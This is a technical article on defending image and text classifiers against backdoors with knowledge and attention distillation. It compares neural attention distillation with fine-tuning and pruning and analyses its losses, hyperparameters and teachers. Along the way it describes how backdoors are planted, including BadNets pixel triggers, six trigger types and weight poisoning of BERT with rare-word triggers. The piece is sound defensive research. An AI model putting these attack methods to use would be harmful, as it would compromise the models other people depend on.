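# Removing backdoors from neural networks by knowledge and attention distillation

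## Backdoors, distillation and the defender's position

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden behaviour, learned in training, that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a pattern, word or phrase that an attacker chose beforehand. The network behaves normally on all other inputs, so its owner has little reason to suspect anything. Knowledge distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Researchers first used it to compress large networks into small ones and later to defend against backdoors. They either repair the backdoored network under a teacher's guidance or use it as the teacher for a new student, which learns from it on inputs without the trigger.

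### How a backdoor gets in

Training a large network is expensive, so many users leave it to somebody else. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) examines users who send the training job to an outside provider and users who download a trained network and adapt it. In both cases, a stranger has had control of the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. An attacker with less access can still use data poisoning, which means slipping altered examples into data that the victim collects and trains on.

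The image example in *BadNets* uses MNIST, a set of greyscale handwritten digits. Gu and colleagues added copies of some training images with a bright pixel, or a small pattern of bright pixels, in the bottom right corner, and labelled the copies as the attacker wanted. With the single pixel, they tried all 90 pairings of a true digit with a wanted digit. Across these pairings, the network missed the attacker's label on at most 0.09% of images with the trigger, and its error on ordinary digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network without a backdoor. Testing on held-out images therefore does not reveal the backdoor, since none of those images contains the trigger.

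For text, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, used rare letter strings such as "cf" as triggers. They planted the backdoor in the weights of BERT, a widely downloaded language model, then fine-tuned those weights as a victim would, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The resulting model gave one scathing review a 0.10% confidence of being positive, which rose to 100% when "cf" was inserted. The backdoor survived partly because fine-tuning hardly changes the internal representation of a word that almost never occurs in the fine-tuning data.

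In the usual formulation, which Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers*, write out, the attacker's network $f$ minimises two losses at once:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,L(f(x),\,y) + L(f(x+\delta),\,t)\,\big]$$

Here $x$ is an ordinary input with correct label $y$, $\delta$ is the trigger, $t$ is the target class and $L$ is the classification loss. The first term keeps the network accurate on ordinary inputs, and the second installs the backdoor. Training doesn't force the two behaviors into separate parts of the network, which is one reason the backdoor is hard to remove.

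Six attacks recur in the image experiments. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021) ran all six in *Neural Attention Distillation*. Before any defence was applied, each one made the network predict the target class on at least 95% of the images with the trigger.

- BadNets: a small checkerboard in the bottom right corner, on images relabelled as the target class.
- Blend: a faint random pattern mixed into the whole image, also with changed labels.
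- Trojan: a small square whose pixels the attacker computes from a trained network.
- Clean-label: a corner grid plus adversarial noise, on images whose labels stay correct.
- SIG: faint sinusoidal stripes across the whole image, again with correct labels.
- Refool: a natural-looking reflection, as if from a window pane, with correct labels.

### What the defender holds and lacks

In most of this work, the defender receives a network that has already been trained and may contain a backdoor. In *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) found that nearly 60% of the defences work after training, while 33% intervene during it.

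Such a defender has the network, including its weights, and a small set of trusted examples called the clean set. Li and colleagues allow 5% of the training data, which is 2,500 images for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Abad and colleagues call access to some clean data a standard assumption in the literature. It is also fairly generous, because the examples have to come from the same kind of data as the original task and somebody has to vouch for them.

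In the post-training setting, the defender has no information specific to the attack, such as the trigger, the target class or the poisoned examples. By contrast, the defences that work during training in the *BackdoorBench* comparison (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) take the poisoned training set as input. Often the defender does not know whether the network has a backdoor, so a repair method must also be harmless to a healthy network. Abad and colleagues complain that papers seldom report how their defence affects a healthy network.

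### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

A good defence lowers the attack success rate (ASR) while preserving clean accuracy. The ASR is the share of inputs with the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wants. For an attack with one target class, this is the share that the model assigns to that class. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger.

Only the experimenter can compute the attack success rate (ASR), since doing so requires the trigger. A defender can measure only clean accuracy and must choose every setting of a method, including when to stop training, without knowing how much of the backdoor is left.

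A network with no backdoor usually still has an ASR above zero, and the value depends on which test images are counted. If the trigger is added to every image in a ten-class test set with equal classes, a perfect classifier that ignores the trigger scores an ASR of 10%, because one image in ten already belongs to the target class. Careful evaluations therefore exclude the target class. For example, *SAGE* (2026), a method for cleaning poisoned training data, counts only the 9,000 CIFAR-10 test images from the other nine classes.

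Even then, the network still makes ordinary mistakes, and some of them count as successful attacks. If a network has a clean accuracy of 81% and spreads its errors evenly over the nine wrong classes, it assigns about 2% of the images from other classes to the target class. With only two classes, every mistake on a non-target input counts as a successful attack. Kurita and colleagues measured attack success only on negative reviews, and their model without a backdoor still classified 4.2% of them as positive when the trigger words were added. The trigger can also cause mistakes by covering part of the image. In the traffic-sign experiments of *BadNets*, a yellow square reduced the accuracy of a network without a backdoor from 90.0% to 82.0%.

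So an ASR of 10% may mean that the backdoor is completely gone under one way of counting and that part of it remains under the other. This ambiguity often arises because, according to Abad and colleagues, over 73% of the defences they reviewed were evaluated on MNIST or CIFAR-10, which both have ten classes.

A defence can also lower ASR by ruining the network, so ASR and clean accuracy mean little separately. *SAGE* reports tests in which a rival defence, FLARE, had the lowest ASR on three of four attacks but clean accuracy of only 46% to 55%, compared with 93% to 95% for SAGE.

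### Fine-tuning and pruning

The simplest way to use a clean set is fine-tuning, which means continuing to train the backdoored network on that set with the correct labels. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, fine-tuning lowered the average ASR over the six attacks from 99.04% to 37.36%, but the results varied widely by attack. Afterward, the ASR was 9.18% for SIG and 75.08% for the clean-label attack.

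Pruning removes neurons that contribute little on clean inputs, in the hope that those neurons encode the backdoor. The common variant, Fine-pruning, then fine-tunes the network. Fine-pruning left an average ASR of 67.00% in the same comparison, and Li and colleagues suspect that the last layer of their small network had too few neurons for backdoor and ordinary functions to be separable.

Both baselines reduce clean accuracy by about three percentage points. An observation in *BadNets* helps explain another weakness they share. In the traffic-sign networks, Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that fired only when the trigger was present. Because these neurons are inactive on clean images, training on clean images does little to change them. When Gu and colleagues retrained only the final layers on Swedish signs, the backdoor weakened but remained. Accuracy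 was 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on images with the trigger.

### How distillation works

Distillation gives the student more to learn from than a correct label. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) observe in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* that the probabilities a classifier gives to wrong answers are informative. A network that recognises a picture of a BMW gives a very small probability to "garbage truck", but a far smaller one to "carrot". The ratio between these probabilities reflects what the network has learned about similarity, which is information that a label alone doesn't contain.

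These small probabilities are too close to zero to have much influence on training, so Hinton and colleagues soften them. A network first computes logits $z_k$, one score for each class $k$, and then turns them into probabilities:

$$q_k = \frac{e^{z_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

The number $\tau$ is the temperature. At $\tau = 1$ these are the ordinary probabilities, and a higher value flattens them. In a three-class example from *Distilling Word Embeddings* (2015), a temperature of 3 turns probabilities of about 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01 into 0.64, 0.22 and 0.14. The order stays the same, but the difference between the second and third classes is now large enough for the student to learn from.

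Training then goes through the transfer set, the inputs on which the student learns to imitate the teacher. Both networks process the same input at the same temperature, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far the student's probabilities $q^S$ are from the teacher's $q^T$:

$$D_{KL}(q^T \,\|\, q^S) = \sum_k q^T_k \,\log\frac{q^T_k}{q^S_k}$$

The divergence is zero when the teacher and student outputs agree exactly. Each class counts in proportion to the probability the teacher gives it, so the loss is largest when the student gives a low probability to a class that has a high probability under the teacher. Training changes only the student's weights. Hinton and colleagues write the loss as a cross-entropy with the teacher's soft outputs, which differs from the divergence by a term that does not depend on the student, so it trains the student in the same way.

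The loss needs no labels. Where labels exist, the usual practice is to add the ordinary classification loss:

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{CE}(y,\,q^S_{\tau=1}) + \lambda\,\tau^2\, D_{KL}(q^T \,\|\, q^S)$$

Gradients from softened outputs shrink as the temperature rises, and the factor $\tau^2$ compensates for this. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with a much lower weight on the labels than on the teacher. At very high temperatures, the method comes close to minimising the squared difference between the two networks' logits.

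In Hinton and colleagues' MNIST test, a small network made 146 errors after normal training and 74 after distillation from a large network that made 67. In another experiment, more directly relevant to backdoors, they removed every 3 from the transfer set, so the student trained without any. Once they corrected the student's general bias against the class 3, which is a single number, it recognised 98.6% of the threes in the test set. The student had learned about the digit from the teacher's outputs for other digits.

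A student can therefore still learn about a kind of input that is missing from the transfer set. A trigger is probably harder to pass on than a 3, though, because many other digits look a little like a 3 and raise the teacher's score for that class, while ordinary images may look nothing like the trigger.

The student can also imitate the teacher's internal activations, the values that its hidden layers compute. The training loss then contains an extra term for each chosen layer, which measures the distance between the two networks' activations on the same input. This is appealing for removing backdoors because two networks may give the same answers on all clean images and still differ inside, where a trigger would take effect. Li and colleagues match attention maps, which combine a layer's activations over its channels into one value per position.

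### Two designs

Defenders can use distillation against backdoors in two ways. In repair, the backdoored network is the student, whereas in copying it is the teacher for a new network that does not start from its weights.

| | Repairing the backdoored network | Copying it into a fresh student |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights of the student | Those of the backdoored network | New ones, usually random |
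| Teacher | A cleaner network, often a fine-tuned copy of the backdoored one | The backdoored network, unchanged |
| Transfer set | The clean set | Inputs without the trigger: clean data or, in data-free distillation, synthetic or unrelated inputs |
| Where the backdoor could survive | In weights that clean inputs hardly affect, or in remnants that the teacher still contains | In the teacher's outputs on the transfer set |

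Repair takes little training because the student can already perform its task. Li and colleagues trained for ten epochs, or ten passes over their 5% of clean data. But the student also starts with the backdoor, which distillation has to remove.

A fresh student starts without the backdoor, which can reach it only through the teacher's outputs. It also has to learn the whole task, which takes more data and time. Hong and colleagues used 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 images and 170 epochs. Their main concern is a user who has only the teacher and no clean data. Such a user cannot carry out the repair as Li and colleagues designed it and has to find a transfer set elsewhere.

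## Neural attention distillation step by step

Li and colleagues introduced neural attention distillation in 2021. It follows the repair design, with a fine-tuned copy of the backdoored network as the teacher. The student learns to match where in each image the teacher's layers are most active. This technique comes from work on compression. In *Paying More Attention to Attention*, Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016) trained small image classifiers to imitate the activity patterns of larger, more accurate ones.

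### The procedure

The defender needs only the backdoored network and the clean set.

1. Copy the backdoored network and fine-tune the copy on the clean set, using the correct labels. Li and colleagues do this for ten epochs.
2. Freeze the copy. It is now the teacher, and its weights do not change again.
3. Go back to the original backdoored network, which is the student. Run both networks on a batch of clean images and compute two losses. One is the cross-entropy between the student's predictions and the correct labels. The other, the attention loss, measures how differently the two networks spread their activity over each image.
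4. Adjust the student's weights to reduce a weighted sum of the two losses. Repeat for up to ten epochs, then keep the student and discard the teacher.

Step 1 is the fine-tuning baseline, which left an average attack success rate of 37.36%. The teacher therefore usually still contains part of the backdoor, but the student ends up with less of it than the teacher.

Training takes only about 400 updates, since a clean set of 2,500 images in batches of 64 gives about 40 updates per epoch for ten epochs. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, starts at 0.1 and falls by a factor of ten after every two epochs, so most of the change happens early.

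In one run against BadNets, the first epoch lowered the ASR from 100% to 1.36% but also cut clean accuracy from 85.86% to 47.25%. After the second epoch, accuracy was back to 77.91% and the ASR had risen to 9.81%. After the fifth, accuracy was 81.55% and the ASR was 4.21%. The early updates evidently damage the whole network badly, and the later ones restore its ordinary function without restoring much of the backdoor.

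In a re-implementation for *Towards Effective and Robust Neural Trojan Defenses via Input Filtering* (2022), a starting learning rate of 0.1 during distillation caused a large loss of clean accuracy that later, smaller updates could hardly repair. The re-implementers instead used 0.0001 with a different optimiser and trained for 20 epochs. The teacher's fine-tuning is just as sensitive to the learning rate. *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (2022) reports results for a larger network, ResNet-18, with a BadNets backdoor. Fine-tuning at 0.1 left a clean accuracy of 32.64%. A rate of 0.01 gave a clean accuracy of 90.70% and an ASR of 15.66%, while 0.001 kept clean accuracy at 94.91% but left the ASR at 100%.

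Training for longer doesn't make the student safer. When Li and colleagues extended distillation to 20 epochs, the student began to overfit to its partly cleaned teacher. They recommend stopping once accuracy on held-out clean images has not improved for a few epochs, which happened around the fifth epoch in their tests. Repeating the whole procedure five times did not lower the ASR further, and in some cases raised it by about two percentage points.

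### Attention maps and the loss

A convolutional layer outputs a stack of grids, called channels, with one activation per position in each. Write $F^l$ for the activations of layer $l$, with $C$ channels of height $H$ and width $W$, and $F^l_i$ for the $i$-th channel. An attention operator $\mathcal{A}$ turns the stack into a single grid, the attention map. Li and colleagues compare two kinds, both taken at each position separately:

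$$\mathcal{A}^p_{\text{sum}}(F^l) = \sum_{i=1}^{C} |F^l_i|^p, \qquad \mathcal{A}^p_{\text{mean}}(F^l) = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C} |F^l_i|^p$$

They try $p=1$ and $p=2$, and use the squared sum, $\mathcal{A}^2_{\text{sum}}$, in their main experiments. A larger $p$ gives more weight to the positions with the strongest activations. All of these operators rely on an assumption stated by Zagoruyko and Komodakis, that the absolute size of an activation indicates how important that neuron is for the given input.

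The attention loss for one layer is the distance between the teacher's map and the student's, after each has been scaled to length one:

$$L_{\text{NAD}}(F^l_T, F^l_S) = \left\| \frac{\mathcal{A}(F^l_T)}{\|\mathcal{A}(F^l_T)\|_2} - \frac{\mathcal{A}(F^l_S)}{\|\mathcal{A}(F^l_S)\|_2} \right\|_2$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_2$ is the Euclidean length of the grid read as one long list of numbers. Because of the scaling, the loss depends only on the pattern of activity, so it is zero if the student is twice as active as the teacher at every position. The entries of a map are never negative, so the distance cannot exceed $\sqrt{2}$, which it reaches when the two networks are active at entirely different positions.

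The student's total loss adds the attention losses of several layers to the cross-entropy:

$$L_{\text{total}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[ L_{CE}(F_S(x), y) + \beta \sum_{l=1}^{K} L_{\text{NAD}}\big(F^l_T(x), F^l_S(x)\big) \Big]$$

$D$ is the clean set, and $\beta$ is the weight of the attention loss. The main experiments use WRN-16-1, a small residual network with 16 layers. Its convolutional blocks form three groups, and Li and colleagues compare the attention maps at the end of each group, so $K=3$.

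### One loss by hand

Suppose that a layer has two channels on a 2 × 2 grid, and list the positions in the order top left, top right, bottom left, bottom right. On a particular clean image, the activations are:

| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Squared-sum map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 3) | (1, 0, 0, 9) |
| Teacher | (2, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (4, 0, 0, 1) |

The student's activity is concentrated in the bottom right corner, where BadNets places its trigger, although this image has no trigger. The teacher is more active in the top left.

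The student's map has length $\sqrt{1^2 + 9^2} = \sqrt{82} \approx 9.06$, and the teacher's has length $\sqrt{4^2 + 1^2} = \sqrt{17} \approx 4.12$. Dividing each map by its length gives about (0.11, 0, 0, 0.99) for the student and (0.97, 0, 0, 0.24) for the teacher. The loss is the distance between the two:

$$\sqrt{(0.970 - 0.110)^2 + (0.243 - 0.994)^2} \approx 1.14$$

That is close to the maximum of 1.41. If training lowers the student's bottom-right activation from 3 to 1, its map becomes (1, 0, 0, 1) and the loss drops to about 0.53. If the top-left activation then rises from 1 to 2, the loss is zero.

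The loss would also be zero if the student's two channels were swapped, with channel 2 active in the top left and channel 1 in the bottom right. An attention map does not show which channel produced the activity, so two networks can have identical maps but work differently internally.

### Why a map, and which operator

Matching the raw activations channel by channel keeps that information, but it left an ASR of 98.44% when Li and colleagues tried it against BadNets on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.81% for attention maps. Clean accuracy was similar, at 82.66% for raw activations and 81.85% for attention maps. Plain fine-tuning also did better than matching raw activations, reducing the ASR to 17.18% for the same attack. A likely reason is that the student and its fine-tuned copy already have similar activations on clean images, so matching them channel by channel changes the student very little.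 These results cover only one attack on one network.

Li and colleagues give two reasons for the advantage of maps. First, a trigger's effect may be spread over many channels, and a map adds it up. Second, the map ties the channels together, so backdoor neurons receive a training signal even when clean images do not activate them.

The second reason needs a qualification. With the squared-sum operator, the signal that a channel receives at some position is proportional to its own activation there. Where the student's map is too high, the loss pushes down every channel that is even slightly active, including channels that already agree with the teacher's. A channel with an activation of exactly zero receives no signal from this term and can change only indirectly, so the loss can act directly on backdoor neurons that respond faintly to clean images, but not on those that don't respond at all.

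On the choice of operator, Li and colleagues compared four versions against BadNets. These are the results after five epochs:

| Operator | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, $p=1$ | 12.28% | 81.50% |
| Sum, $p=1$ | 6.89% | 81.46% |
| Mean, $p=2$ | 4.60% | 81.30% |
| Sum, $p=2$ | 4.21% | 81.55% |

They conclude that the squared sum is best overall. But the mean is the sum divided by the number of channels, and scaling each map to length one cancels that constant, so the two operators give the same loss under the published formula. The gap between 12.28% and 6.89% must then come from chance or from details of the code that the formula leaves out. Either way, differences of a few percentage points between single runs mean little here. Squaring does seem to help, since both squared versions beat both unsquared ones.

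Zagoruyko and Komodakis saw a similar pattern when they used attention maps for compression, where the goal is accuracy. Their small student, also a WRN-16-1, had an 8.77% error on CIFAR-10 when trained without a teacher. With a wider teacher, squared-sum maps reduced this to 7.93%, and the other operators gave between 7.99% and 8.09%. Matching full activations reduced it only to 8.51%.

### Results against six attacks

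The main experiment covers the six attacks from BadNets to Refool. Li and colleagues trained the networks for five of them on CIFAR-10 and the network for Refool on GTSRB, a set of German traffic sign images. Every defence had the same 5% of clean training data. Besides fine-tuning and Fine-pruning, they tested mode connectivity repair, which trains a continuous path of networks between two endpoints and uses one from partway along it. They used the backdoored network for both endpoints and trained the path for 100 epochs.

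The first five columns of figures give the ASR in percent, and the last gives clean accuracy before and after neural attention distillation (NAD).

| Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | Mode connectivity repair | NAD | Clean accuracy with NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 | 17.18 | 99.73 | 4.65 | 4.77 | 85.65 → 81.17 |
| Trojan | 100 | 71.76 | 41.00 | 41.25 | 19.63 | 81.24 → 79.16 |
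| Blend | 99.97 | 36.60 | 93.62 | 64.33 | 4.04 | 84.95 → 81.68 |
| Clean-label | 99.21 | 75.08 | 29.88 | 32.95 | 9.18 | 82.43 → 80.34 |
| SIG | 99.91 | 9.18 | 74.26 | 1.62 | 2.52 | 84.36 → 81.95 |
| Refool | 95.16 | 14.38 | 63.49 | 8.76 | 3.18 | 82.38 → 80.73 |
| Average | 99.04 | 37.36 | 67.00 | 25.59 | 7.22 | 83.50 → 80.83 |

Attention distillation has the lowest average by a wide margin. Mode connectivity repair is slightly better on BadNets and SIG but fails badly on Blend.

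The ASR varies considerably around this average. At 81% accuracy, ordinary mistakes alone would give an ASR of about 2%, so little or nothing is left of the SIG backdoor, and not much of BadNets or Blend. The clean-label backdoor is still noticeable, and the Trojan trigger still works on almost one image in five. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022) call the remaining ASR non-negligible in *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation* and offer their own method as a remedy.

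Clean accuracy fell by 2.66 percentage points on average, with drops ranging from 1.65 points for Refool to 4.48 for BadNets. The other defences reduced it by about as much or slightly more. Fine-pruning's loss was similar by design, because Li and colleagues pruned until its accuracy matched that of their own method. However, the backdoored CIFAR-10 networks started at only 81% to 86% accuracy, while Zagoruyko and Komodakis got about 91% from the same architecture with ordinary training. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much accuracy a well-trained network would lose.

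Data augmentation, the random changes made to the training images, could account for some of the benefit but not all of it. Both distillation and the fine-tuning baseline used random crops, mirroring and Cutout, which blanks out a square of the image, yet fine-tuning left an ASR far above distillation's 7.22%. When Li and colleagues tested Cutout separately, the average ASR was 59.80%. With Mixup, which blends pairs of training images, it was 69.69%.

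Retraining on correctly labeled images that carry the trigger is a more demanding comparison, because it directly teaches the network to ignore the trigger. Against BadNets, this gave an ASR of 3.91% with the true trigger and 4.96% with one reconstructed by a program called MESA, about the same as distillation. Against the clean-label attack, retraining with the true trigger left an ASR of 25.23%, while distillation, which doesn't require knowing the trigger, left 9.18%. Li and colleagues attribute retraining's weaker result to the attack's adversarial noise, which retraining on the trigger doesn't address.

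They also tested a BadNets variant with no single target class, in which each class $i$ becomes class $i+1$ when the trigger is present. This backdoor is harder to install and had an ASR of only 79% before distillation, which lowered it to 9.7%.

The method's performance depends heavily on the size of the clean set. With 1% of the training data (500 images for CIFAR-10), the average ASR was 35.93%, and clean accuracy fell by 4.69 points. Plain fine-tuning gives about the same protection with 5% of the data. With 20%, or 10,000 images, the ASR was close to zero. Mode connectivity repair did equally well at that size, and fine-tuning was only about ten points worse. The method's advantage over fine-tuning is thus much larger at 5% than at 20%.

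### Choosing β

For these results, Li and colleagues set $\beta$ separately for each attack, which a real defender cannot do because they cannot measure the ASR. Their summary of the six attack configurations lists the triggers and the share of poisoned images but not the values of $\beta$. In an additional test with a BadNets trigger in the centre of the image, they set $\beta$ to 20,000 for the full-strength trigger and 10,000 for fainter ones.

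They recommend raising $\beta$ until clean accuracy falls below an acceptable threshold, which requires only clean images. This rule relies on their observation that a larger $\beta$ always lowered the ASR, which left clean accuracy as the only limit on $\beta$. At $\beta = 50{,}000$, the repaired network lost more than 50% of its clean accuracy.

The size of these numbers is puzzling. With the loss as printed, the attention losses of three groups add up to at most 4.2, and the cross-entropy of a network that guesses evenly among ten classes is 2.3, so with a weight of 10,000 the labels would have little influence. Zagoruyko and Komodakis use a weight of about 0.1, obtained by dividing 1,000 by the number of positions in the map and by the batch size. The larger values probably belong to code that averages the loss over positions instead of taking the length of the whole difference. The same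 value of $\beta$ may therefore have a quite different effect in another implementation. In BackdoorBench's *defense.nad*, a public implementation, the user sets three values of $\beta$, one per layer, as well as the power $p$ and the number of epochs for the teacher.

*Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* includes a systematic search over $\beta$, made so that neural attention distillation could serve as a well-tuned competitor to the paper's own defence. The search uses ResNet-18 with the attention loss on the last residual group only, and a clean set of 5%. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, it gave these results:

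| β | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy (%) | 92.96 | 91.87 | 90.47 | 86.26 | 65.26 | 19.91 |
| ASR (%) | 27.74 | 7.92 | 1.20 | 1.74 | 5.81 | 0.40 |

Before the repair, clean accuracy was 94.92%. The ASR falls at first, as Li and colleagues would expect, but it rises again between 1,500 and 2,500 while accuracy collapses. The useful range is narrow and depends on the data and the network. The search covered 5,000 to 10,000 on a 30-class subset of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, and 10 to 70 on a set of faces with another architecture, DenseNet-121.

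To check the clean-accuracy rule against these figures, suppose a defender accepts a loss of up to five percentage points in clean accuracy and picks the largest tested $\beta$ that stays within that limit. The table below compares the result with the setting that the paper reports as its best, which could be chosen only by knowing the ASR. WaNet is an attack that uses a slight warping of the image as its trigger. The clean-label row is for a weak version with only 0.6% of the training images poisoned.

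| Data and attack | β by the rule | ASR | Reported best β | ASR | Accuracy lost at reported best (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 1,500 | 1.20% | 1,500 | 1.20% | 4.45 |
| CIFAR-10, Blend | 1,000 | 1.51% | 1,000 | 1.51% | 4.42 |
| CIFAR-10, WaNet | 1,000 | 9.49% | 1,000 | 9.49% | 2.46 |
| CIFAR-10, clean-label | 1,500 | 38.53% | 2,000 | 9.99% | 9.22 |
| ImageNet subset, BadNets | 7,000 | 16.99% | 8,000 | 5.81% | 6.74 |
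| ImageNet subset, Blend | 6,000 | 75.79% | 8,000 | 8.15% | 11.19 |
| ImageNet subset, WaNet | 8,000 | 45.97% | 9,000 | 31.43% | 5.71 |

On CIFAR-10, the rule works for the first three attacks. It fails for the weak clean-label attack and for all three attacks on the ImageNet subset, where a large part of the backdoor survives. A defender who tolerated a loss of only three points on CIFAR-10 would stop at $\beta = 500$ for BadNets and keep an ASR of 27.74%.

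On the face images, even clean accuracy goes up and down as $\beta$ grows. For BadNets, it falls from 89.79% at $\beta=10$ to 76.62% at $\beta=40$, then climbs to 87.29% at $\beta=60$. A defender who raised $\beta$ step by step and tolerated a five-point drop in clean accuracy would stop at 10, where the ASR is 36.02%, and never reach 60, where it is 9.49%.

For the Blend attack on the ImageNet subset, raising $\beta$ by one step, from 6,000 to 7,000, lowers clean accuracy by 2.69 points and the ASR from 75.79% to 15.12%. The defender can measure only the drop in clean accuracy, which looks like a reason to stop raising $\beta$.

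## Why a fine-tuned copy can serve as the teacher

When distillation is used for compression, the teacher is the better network, and the student does well if it comes close. In neural attention distillation, the teacher is a fine-tuned copy of the backdoored network and often still responds to the trigger, so a student that imitated it perfectly would also respond. Yet in Li and colleagues' main experiment, the student had a lower ASR than the fine-tuned network for all six attacks.

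The gap was widest for a BadNets trigger in the centre of the image, where fine-tuning left an ASR of 90.77% and distillation left 5.83%. These comparisons use the fine-tuning baseline in place of the teacher. Li and colleagues trained the baseline until it converged but the teacher for only ten epochs, and they do not report the teacher's ASR.

### When the student is no cleaner

Later experiments show that the student does not always improve on its teacher. In *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) tested fine-tuning and distillation on a larger network, PreAct-ResNet18, against ten attacks on CIFAR-10, using BackdoorBench's default settings and 5% of the training data. The average attack success rate was 38.81% after fine-tuning and 23.69% after distillation.

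Distillation still helped against the Trojan attack, leaving an attack success rate of 5.77% compared with 35.50% for fine-tuning. But it left 55.04% for Blend and more than 70% for two other attacks, LF, which uses a low-frequency pattern, and SSBA, which gives each image its own trigger. Fine-tuning had left between 82% and 94% for these three. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, a 2024 survey, questions whether the method works at all when fine-tuning fails to clean the teacher. The centre trigger shows that it can, but the results for Blend, LF and SSBA fit the survey's doubt and show that it is unreliable in such cases.

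*Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2024) provides a more direct comparison because it also measures the teachers. It applies neural attention distillation to image encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of features that other people use to build classifiers. The backdoors came from two attacks, BadEncoder and BASSL. The paper reports the attack success rate (ASR) for classifiers built on the encoder, one for each of three tasks.

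| Attack | Task | Fine-tuned teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 5.23% | 6.44% |
| BadEncoder | House numbers (SVHN) | 37.06% | 51.71% |
| BadEncoder | Photographs (STL-10) | 22.51% | 24.37% |
| BASSL | Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 5.32% | 3.38% |
| BASSL | House numbers (SVHN) | 23.41% | 10.80% |
| BASSL | Photographs (STL-10) | 13.01% | 13.80% |

The student was cleaner than its fine-tuned teacher in only two of the six cases. Han and colleagues also made teachers in three other ways, two based on pruning and one on reconstructing the trigger. With those teachers, the student was cleaner in 16 of 18 cases, although the teachers were less accurate on average than the fine-tuned ones. So a student can improve on its teacher, but in these encoders it did so least reliably when the teacher was a fine-tuned copy.

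### Changing the teacher

Li and colleagues tried four pairings of three networks: the backdoored network, its fine-tuned copy, and a new network trained from scratch on the 5% clean set.

| Teacher | Student | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned copy | Backdoored network | The standard method |
| Backdoored network | Fine-tuned copy | ASR falls only slightly |
| Fine-tuned copy | Fine-tuned copy | ASR falls drastically |
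| New network | Backdoored network | Average ASR falls by more than 80%, with a large loss of clean accuracy |

Imitation is a hard way to explain the result for two fine-tuned copies. If both copies are the same network, their attention maps agree at the start, so the attention loss begins near zero and the student has nothing to copy. Fine-tuning a second time is not enough either, since Li and colleagues found that repeated fine-tuning brought no further improvement against BadNets. The attention loss therefore seems to help other than by passing on a cleaner pattern of activity.

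A network trained from scratch has no backdoor, so it seems like a better teacher than a fine-tuned copy. To test different architectures against BadNets, Li and colleagues trained five such teachers on 5% of the data. In the names below, the first number is the depth and the second is the width. The student was always the backdoored WRN-16-1.

| Teacher | Teacher's clean accuracy | Student's clean accuracy | Student's ASR |
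|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-10-2 | 63.78% | 78.36% | 4.68% |
| WRN-16-1 | 61.21% | 74.53% | 4.55% |
| WRN-16-2 | 64.25% | 78.68% | 3.04% |
| WRN-40-1 | 63.35% | 78.87% | 2.95% |
| WRN-40-2 | 64.53% | 79.07% | 3.74% |

Every student was 13 to 16 percentage points more accurate than its teacher. This is possible because the attention loss transfers only where a network is active, and the rest comes from the labels and the student's own weights. With the fine-tuned copy as teacher, the student had an ASR of 4.77% and an accuracy of 81.17%. Compared with that, the new teachers lowered the student's ASR by at most two points and its accuracy by two to seven points. So, at least against BadNets, an accurate teacher that keeps some of its backdoor is more useful than a clean but less accurate one.

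More data did not change this. With 20% of the training set, a new teacher lowered the ASR by a further 0.15 points but also lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. The new teacher did better than the fine-tuned copy against the Trojan attack, one of the two attacks that fine-tuning handled worst in the main experiment. Xia and colleagues later compared teachers of several sizes and describe a trade-off, with larger teachers improving accuracy but also raising the ASR. The five results above show no such trade-off, but they cover only one attack.

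Li and colleagues saw overfitting in 20-epoch runs. This is a risk because the teacher still has part of the backdoor, and a student that follows it too closely should regain some of it. The published schedule reduces the learning rate to a hundred-thousandth of its starting value after ten epochs, so the longer runs presumably used a schedule that reduces it more slowly. Early stopping helps only if the ASR is still low when clean accuracy levels off, and the defender cannot check whether it is.

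### Maps and raw activations

Li and colleagues' first argument for attention maps is that they add up a trigger's effect, which is scattered across channels. To illustrate this, they plot all 64 channels of the last group for an image with a BadNets trigger. In the attention map, the trigger formed one bright region. Fine-tuning had already weakened that region in the teacher and strengthened the ordinary activity. They argue that matching the maps passes this improvement to the student, where it accumulates.

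However, these plots come from an image with the trigger, while distillation uses only clean images, so the loss never includes the trigger's summed effect. The loss can affect the backdoor only through the backdoor neurons' activity on clean images. The argument about scattered channels therefore depends on the argument about gradients.

Raw activations probably failed as a target because the student already matched its teacher closely on clean images, and having to match them kept it from changing much. An attention map leaves the student more freedom to change, because many different combinations of channel activations can produce the same map.

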